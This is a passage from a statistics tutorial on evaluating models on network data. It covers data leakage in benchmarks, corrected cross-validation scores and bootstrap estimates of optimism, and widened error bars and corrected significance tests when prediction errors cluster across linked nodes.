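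A random forest on the transactions' features scored highest, at 0.821, but that score is doubtful too. Liang and colleagues note that some of the features summarise the activity of the addresses involved over a period extending past the test period. Splitting the data by time cannot remove this information from the features.

The procedure for running a test can also leak information. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) audits the four tasks in the Temporal Graph Benchmark that involve predicting how strongly each node will interact with others in a future period. All four leak future information, even though their data are split chronologically. The data files and the script that generates the labels have not changed since 2023, so the leak affects every published result obtained with the official files and evaluation loop.

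## Correcting the score and its error bars by calculation

Graph-aware splits leave less data for training, and on a densely linked network a buffer may leave almost none. An analyst can instead keep the random folds, estimate the optimism and add it to the score. This uses all the labelled nodes but requires a model of how strongly labels are correlated between nodes. A related calculation gives how much wider the error bars should be when a model's mistakes cluster in the network.

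### Adding the optimism to the score

Rabinowicz and Rosset proposed a corrected cross-validation score, the ordinary score plus an estimate of its optimism. For squared error, and a model that predicts with weighted sums of the training labels, the covariance formula derived earlier gives

corrected score = ordinary score + (2/n) × [Σ h_ij c_ij − Σ h_ij c*_ij]

Both sums run over all pairs of the n labelled nodes. Here h_ij is the weight the model gives to node j's label when it predicts node i, and it is 0 if the two nodes are in the same fold. The term c_ij is the covariance between the two labels with the features held fixed, and c*_ij is the covariance node j's label would have with the label of a future node in i's place. If future nodes are unrelated to the training nodes, c*_ij is 0. Statisticians usually write the first sum as the trace tr(HC), where the smoother matrix H contains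 the weights and C is the covariance matrix.

Suppose a community has six labelled nodes, any two of their labels have a correlation of 0.5, and leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each label from the mean of the other five. Each of the 30 ordered pairs has a weight of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.5, so the first sum is 3. If future nodes come from unrelated communities, the second sum is 0 and the correction is 2/6 × 3 = 1. This raises the expected score from 0.6 to 1.6, which is the error calculated earlier for a new community. If future nodes have a correlation of 0.2 with the training nodes, the second sum is 1.2 and the correction is 2/6 × (3 − 1.2) = 0.6.

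The correction can also be negative. If an analyst labels one page at each of many universities and then predicts other pages at the same universities, the labelled pages may be unrelated to one another but related to the pages being predicted. The ordinary score then overestimates the error.

The formula stays valid even if the predictive model is a poor choice, as long as the covariances are right. Rabinowicz and Rosset also tried an older formula, which Altman proposed for time series in 1990. It inflates the error on the training data by a factor that depends on the weights and covariances. In their numerical tests, the average of its estimates was not on the same scale as the true error.

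### Tests of the correction on grouped data

In the simulations with clusters of 50 observations described earlier, a regression trained on 400 observations had a true error of 60.0 on new clusters. The corrected score averaged 60.1 over 1,000 simulated datasets, whether Rabinowicz and Rosset supplied the true variances or estimated them from each dataset.

Individual scores varied much more. Their standard deviation was 12.1 with the true variances and 13.0 with estimated ones, so a single corrected score was often off by a fifth of the true error. Estimating the variances increased the standard deviation more in small samples, from 14.4 to 16.0 with 300 observations but only from 11.3 to 11.9 with 500.

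This variation limits how much the correction helps in choosing a model. The researchers compared eight regressions of increasing size. When the models also estimated each cluster's effect, choosing by the corrected score found the truly best one more often than choosing by the ordinary score. The two scores did equally well when the models ignored those effects.

The correction also worked on two real datasets. For all three models on the Black Friday purchases, the corrected score was closer than the ordinary score to the error on new customers.

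The other dataset covers house values in California, and several observations often share the same coordinates. The researchers trained three models on 700 randomly chosen locations and tested them on the remaining 3,653. The largest model, with seven predictors, was best. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated error most for the smaller models, whereas on the purchases it did so most for the largest model. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias simply by preferring simpler models. The corrected score identified the best model on both datasets.

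### A bootstrap for other models

Graph neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression do not predict with fixed weighted sums of labels, so the closed form does not apply to them. In *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, Yuval and Rosset estimate the covariance by simulation instead, with a parametric bootstrap. It draws artificial labels from a fitted statistical model and measures how closely the predictions follow them. If future cases will share no influences with the training data, the steps are:

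1. Fit a statistical model in which each label depends on the case's features and on random effects that related cases share.
2. Draw new random effects from the fitted distribution.
3. Draw an artificial label for every case from its actual features and the new effects.
4. Run the whole cross-validation on the artificial labels and record the held-out predictions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. For each case, compute the covariance across the repetitions between its artificial label and L2(ŷ), the part of the loss that multiplies the label.
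6. Average these covariances over all cases and add the result to the ordinary score.

If future cases will share some effects with the training data, the simulation must hold those effects fixed while the others vary. For example, a model might make predictions for pages from new departments at universities already in the training data. The analyst draws the university effects in an outer loop and, for each draw, redraws the department effects many times in an inner loop. The covariance within the inner loop then comes only from influences that future pages won't share.

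Such simulations take a lot of computation. In one experiment, Yuval and Rosset used 20 outer and 30 inner draws with 11 folds, which would require 6,600 training runs without a shortcut. For regression models, they fit the coefficients once on the real data and approximate each refit with a single adjustment step. This way, correcting three logistic regressions with 200 draws each took about six seconds.

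Yuval and Rosset propose two shortcuts for neural networks. One starts every refit from the weights learned on the real data and limits further training. The other fixes all layers except the last and treats the last layer as a regression. They expect both to underestimate the optimism, because a network that can change only a little cannot fit the artificial labels as closely as one trained from scratch.

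The corrected score ranked the three logistic regressions described earlier correctly by cross-entropy, but ordinary cross-validation did not. In a simulation with counts as labels and 1,000 training sets, the bootstrap with full refits was unbiased. When all random effects were new, its scores also varied about 7 per cent less than those from ordinary cross-validation. The single-step shortcut left some bias, but much less than ordinary cross-validation did.

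Yuval and Rosset's neural network experiments used photographs and rental listings. In the photograph experiment, they trained a network to detect smiles on about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and tested it on 900 other celebrities. Over 200 repetitions of about 50 minutes each, the last-layer shortcut accounted for most of the gap between the ordinary score and the error on new faces.

The rental task was to predict whether a New York listing offers hot water. The researchers trained on listings in 100 small areas, each 100 metres across, and tested on 500 others. A correction that started from learned weights and used only 20 bootstrap draws reduced the bias most clearly for the share of misclassified listings. It worked less well for cross-entropy because it did not reproduce the occasional very large true errors.

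### What a network requires

To use either method on a network, an analyst needs a covariance for every pair of nodes. The simplest choice is one shared effect per community, which has the same form as the clusters in these experiments. Another is an autoregressive model, in which the unexplained part of each node's label depends on those of its neighbours:

u_i = φ × (average of u_j over the neighbours j of node i) + ε_i

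The noise terms ε_i are independent with variance σ², and φ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the dependence. If W is the matrix that averages over neighbours and I is the identity matrix, the covariance matrix is

C = σ² (I − φW)⁻¹ (I − φWᵀ)⁻¹

With φ = 0.5 on the two triangles, the correlation is 0.60 between A1 and A2, 0.55 between A1 and A3, and 0.36 between A3 and B3, the two nodes whose link joins the triangles. The correlation falls to 0.16 between A1 and B3, which are two links apart, and to 0.07 between A1 and B1, which are three links apart.

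Suppose the model predicts each node from the average of its neighbours, u is the whole label, and σ² is 1. The expected leave-one-out error is 0.96, while always predicting the overall mean has an error of 1.59. If the model must predict nodes in an unrelated region from averages of these same nodes, the correction is 1.73 and the corrected error is 2.69. The neighbour average looks much better than the overall mean in cross-validation but would be much worse in the new region.

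An error in the estimated covariance directly changes the corrected score. In the six-node community, where the correlation is 0.5, an analyst who estimates it as 0.3 would add 0.6 instead of 1 and report a score of 1.2 instead of 1.6. An estimate of 0.7 would give 2.0.

Besides the difficulty of estimating φ and σ², the form of the model may also be wrong. In their simulations, Rabinowicz and Rosset knew which observations shared an effect and estimated only the strength of those effects. In a network, similarity may follow a few hubs, or communities that the links show only partly. The purchase and house-value data are a better guide to performance with an imperfect covariance model, since nobody knows the true covariances there.

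The correction also depends on how the statistical model separates the effects of features from unexplained influences. If the model uses the features too crudely, it will treat some similarity that the features could explain anywhere in the network as a shared local effect, and the correction will be too large. If the features reveal which community a node belongs to, a flexible model can attribute the community's effect to them, making both the estimated covariance and the correction too small. This is a particular risk with node embeddings and coordinates.

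The covariance with future nodes, c*, is even harder to estimate. Data from one network show how labels vary within it but give no direct evidence about an influence that all its nodes share. For new regions of the same network, the analyst can adapt Yuval and Rosset's method for the rental listings, which sets c* to the average covariance between cases in different areas. For another network, the analyst has to estimate c* from similar networks or assume a value.

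Both papers tested the correction on groups and maps, not on linked nodes, so its accuracy on networks is unknown. A network with many communities would allow a test like the one with new customers, in which the corrected score is computed from some communities and compared with the error on the others. The formula also assumes that predictions will vary as much in use as in the test, which is often false in networks. Until the correction has been tested on networks, it would be sensible to report corrected scores for a range of plausible covariances, alongside a score from held-out communities.

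### The standard error when mistakes cluster

The usual formula makes a score's error bar too narrow if the model's errors tend to occur together on linked nodes. Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011) calculated how much too narrow it is in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*.

Let e_i be 1 if the model misclassifies test node i and 0 otherwise, and let p be the expected error rate. Each e_i has variance p(1 − p). The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n², where n is now the number of test nodes. If linked test nodes have errors with correlation ρ and unlinked ones are independent, the covariances add up to |L| × ρ × p(1 − p), so

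variance of the test error = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + ρ|L|/n)

Here |L| is the number of ordered pairs of linked test nodes, so each link counts twice and |L|/n is the average number of test neighbours per test node. The effective sample size, the number of independent nodes that would give an equally precise estimate, is n/(1 + ρ|L|/n).

Suppose a model has an error rate of 20 per cent on 1,000 test nodes, with |L| = 5,000 and ρ = 0.1. Each test node then has five test neighbours on average. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1.5, which raises the standard error to 1.55 points and lowers the effective sample size to about 667. The 95 per cent interval widens from about 2.5 points on either side of the score to 3.0. Mistakenly counting each link once would give a standard error of 1.41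 points and an effective sample size of 800.

A correlation of 0.1 between errors at linked nodes is easy to miss. If 20 per cent of predictions are wrong, it raises the share of links with errors at both ends from 4 per cent, the figure for independent errors, to only 5.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues estimate the correlation, ρ, from the numbers of links with errors at both ends, one end or neither.

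The variance depends on the split because the split determines how many correlated nodes are in the test set together. In a network where every node has 25 links, each test node has five test neighbours on average if the test set is a random fifth of the nodes, and nearly 25 if it is made of whole, well-separated communities. The table uses an error rate of 20 per cent, 1,000 test nodes and a correlation of 0.1 throughout.

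| Test nodes whose errors are correlated with a given node's | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.26 |
| 5 neighbours | 667 | 1.55 |
| 25 neighbours | 286 | 2.37 |
| 49 others in a community of 50 | 169 | 3.07 |

Prediction errors may also be more strongly correlated within held-out communities, because a model without nearby labels misses the same local influences at every node there. A split that removes optimism can therefore give a much less precise score.

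The last row of the table applies when errors are correlated across a whole community, including between unlinked nodes. Counting only each node's five direct neighbours would give an effective sample size of 667 instead of 169. The assumption that unlinked nodes have independent errors can also be impossible to satisfy. If 25 nodes link to one hub and not to each other, their errors cannot all be independent of one another if each has a correlation above 0.2 with the hub's error. Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the assumed covariances are possible, but found that their correction worked reasonably well even when the data violated it.

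### Which claim the error bar supports

The wider interval is unnecessary when the analyst has fixed the model and wants to know its error on the unlabelled nodes of the same network, and the test nodes are a random sample from the same pool as those nodes. The model's result on each node is then fixed, and the only randomness is in which nodes the analyst tested. If many unlabelled nodes remain, the standard error in the example is about 1.26 points, however strongly the mistakes cluster. By the same reasoning, Wadoux and colleagues recommended random samples for maps.

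*Validation of Network Classifiers* (2012) gives error bounds for this transductive setting that hold for any model of the network, as long as the unlabelled nodes are selected independently. The bounds would not apply if, for instance, a shop had left its least popular products unlabelled.

The wider interval is the right one for claims about other networks, or about what the error would have been if the network's shared influences had turned out differently. A test set from one community may have been unusually easy to predict, and we can't detect this by testing on 1,000 nodes from that community. Neither interval corrects for optimistic bias, so a score from an unsuitable split is still too optimistic, however narrow its interval.

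### Why equal models look different

Researchers often compare two models by drawing several random splits of one network, scoring both models on each split and applying a t-test, which compares the average difference between the models with how much the scores vary. At the common 5 per cent significance level, the test should produce a false positive, a difference found between two equally good models, about 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues report false positive rates of up to 50 per cent in their own earlier experiments with overlapping samples of a network.

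The t-test treats the splits as separate experiments, but their test sets contain many of the same nodes. In a network of 300 nodes with 30 per cent labelled, each random split leaves 210 nodes to test, and two test sets share 147 nodes on average. If a model is usually wrong on the same nodes, its scores will be similar from split to split, and the t-test will make them look more precise than they are.

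Wang and colleagues give a formula for the effect of the overlap alone:

variance of the scores = p(1 − p)/n × [1 − (n − 1)/(m − 1) × ((q − p)/(1 − p))²]

Here m is the number of nodes in the network, n is the number in each test set, and p is the overall error rate. A fraction p of the nodes are hard for the model, and q is the chance that it misclassifies a hard node in any one split. If q = p, all nodes are equally hard and the bracket equals 1.

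With m = 300, n = 210, p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the bracket is 0.45. The variance of the scores is then less than half what independent test sets would give, and the test statistic is about 1.5 times too large. Correlated errors increase this shortfall in variance, because they raise the variance across independent networks, and resampling one network captures only part of that increase.

This explains why the problem is worst when few nodes have labels. Fewer labels usually mean larger test sets, which overlap more. Drawing more splits does not help, because the t-test counts each one as new evidence even though the network contains no new nodes.

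Dietterich (1998) compared five statistical tests for deciding whether one learning algorithm outperforms another, and concluded that researchers should never use a t-test on repeated random splits. A t-test on the folds of tenfold cross-validation gave somewhat too many false positives. In network data, correlation between linked nodes increases false positives further.

### Network cross-validation and the corrected t-test

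Network cross-validation avoids the overlap by testing each node once. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, which some earlier studies of network classifiers had lacked:

1. Divide the nodes into k test sets that do not overlap.
2. For each test set, choose the training nodes from the rest of the network, with as many labels as the experiment calls for.
3. Train the model and predict all the nodes outside the training set together, including those that are not in the test set.
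4. Score only the nodes in the test set.
5. Apply a paired t-test to the k differences between the models' scores.

The third step is necessary because unlabelled nodes influence one another's predictions. In the network of 300 nodes, each of the ten test sets contains 30 nodes. With 90 labelled nodes, the model predicts the other 210 in every round, but the analyst scores only 30 of them. This procedure makes the comparison between models fairer, but it does not remove the optimism of a random split, because the test nodes still have training neighbours.

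Scoring only 30 nodes at a time makes real differences hard to detect, so Wang and colleagues proposed keeping the larger, overlapping test sets and correcting the t-test. The correction replaces the observed variance of each model's scores with p(1 − p)/n × (1 + ρ|L|/n), the variance expected from independent test sets with correlated errors. For a paired test, the analyst stretches each model's scores around their mean until they have this variance, then computes the differences.

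They compared the three methods on simulated classifiers with equal error rates but different mistakes, repeating each experiment 500 times with ten splits. They then made one classifier worse than the other to measure how often each method detects a real difference. The last column gives the result for a gap of four percentage points with 30 per cent of nodes labelled.

| Method | Nodes scored per split | False positives | Detects a 4-point difference |
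|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on repeated random splits | 210 | Up to 50% in earlier work | Most often, but unreliable |
| Network cross-validation | 30 | Low | 20% |
| Corrected t-test | 210 | Slightly lower still | 80% |

The researchers also compared two real methods, the weighted vote among neighbours and a Bayesian classifier that uses only neighbours' labels. To make the two about equally good, they made some of the better one's predictions wrong until the gap between them was at most half a percentage point. On synthetic networks of 300 nodes, the corrected test gave less than half as many false positives as the uncorrected one and slightly fewer than network cross-validation.

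The results were similar on 1,543 films released in the United States between 2003 and 2007. Wang and colleagues grouped the films by studio into six networks, linked films with a common producer, and predicted which would earn more than $60 million. The corrected test had about as many false positives as network cross-validation and detected differences much more often.

These experiments used networks of about 300 nodes, and the correction may not be large enough in other settings. It adjusts the variance of each score, but the t-test still divides that variance by the number of splits. Ten test sets of 210 nodes therefore count as 2,100 independent nodes, although the network has only 300. This matters most when the claim is about other networks and a model is consistently wrong on the same nodes. If the errors of linked nodes are also only weakly correlated, the variance adjustment is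 too small to make up for the repeated counting.

### Testing the difference on each node

An analyst can avoid the overlap by using a single test set and comparing the two models node by node. McNemar's test, which did not produce too many false positives in Dietterich's comparison, counts the nodes that only one of the models gets wrong. Suppose that among 1,000 test nodes, model A alone is wrong on 60 and model B alone on 40. The test statistic is (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0, which gives a p-value of 0.046, a significant difference at the 5 per cent level.

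McNemar's test also assumes independent nodes, but the same variance formula applies. Let the difference at each node be 1 if only A is wrong, −1 if only B is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the differences at linked nodes have a correlation of 0.1 and each test node has five test neighbours, the variance is again 1.5 times as large. The statistic falls to 2.0/√1.5 = 1.63 and the p-value rises to 0.10, so the apparent advantage of B could easily be due to chance. Repeating the comparison on other splits is still useful for showing how much the result depends on the choice of training nodes, but it does not provide additional independent evidence.

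More recent work on treatment effects in networks uses a variance estimate that does not require one correlation for all links. It weights each pair of nodes by the distance between them. Applied to test errors, it would be

variance of the test error = (1/n²) × Σ K(d_ij) (e_i − ē)(e_j − ē)

The sum runs over all pairs of test nodes, including each node paired with itself. Here ē is the average error, d_ij is the number of links between nodes i and j, and K is a weight that is 1 for a node paired with itself and falls to 0 beyond a chosen distance. The estimate therefore includes correlations between nodes two or three links apart, which Wang and colleagues' formula omits.

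*Graph Neural Networks for Generalized Mundlak Estimator under Network Confounding* (2026) uses this kind of estimate for treatment effects and proves that it tends to overestimate the variance in large networks. This would make comparisons between models cautious, but the proof assumes that dependence fades with distance.

The method can fail when most nodes are only a few links apart. If K were 1 for every pair, the sum would equal the square of Σ(e_i − ē), which is always zero, so the estimated variance would be zero however uncertain the score was. In the H&M product network, a cut-off of three or four links would include most pairs and could make the variance estimate too small. The estimate would be much more trustworthy on a road network, where distances are long.
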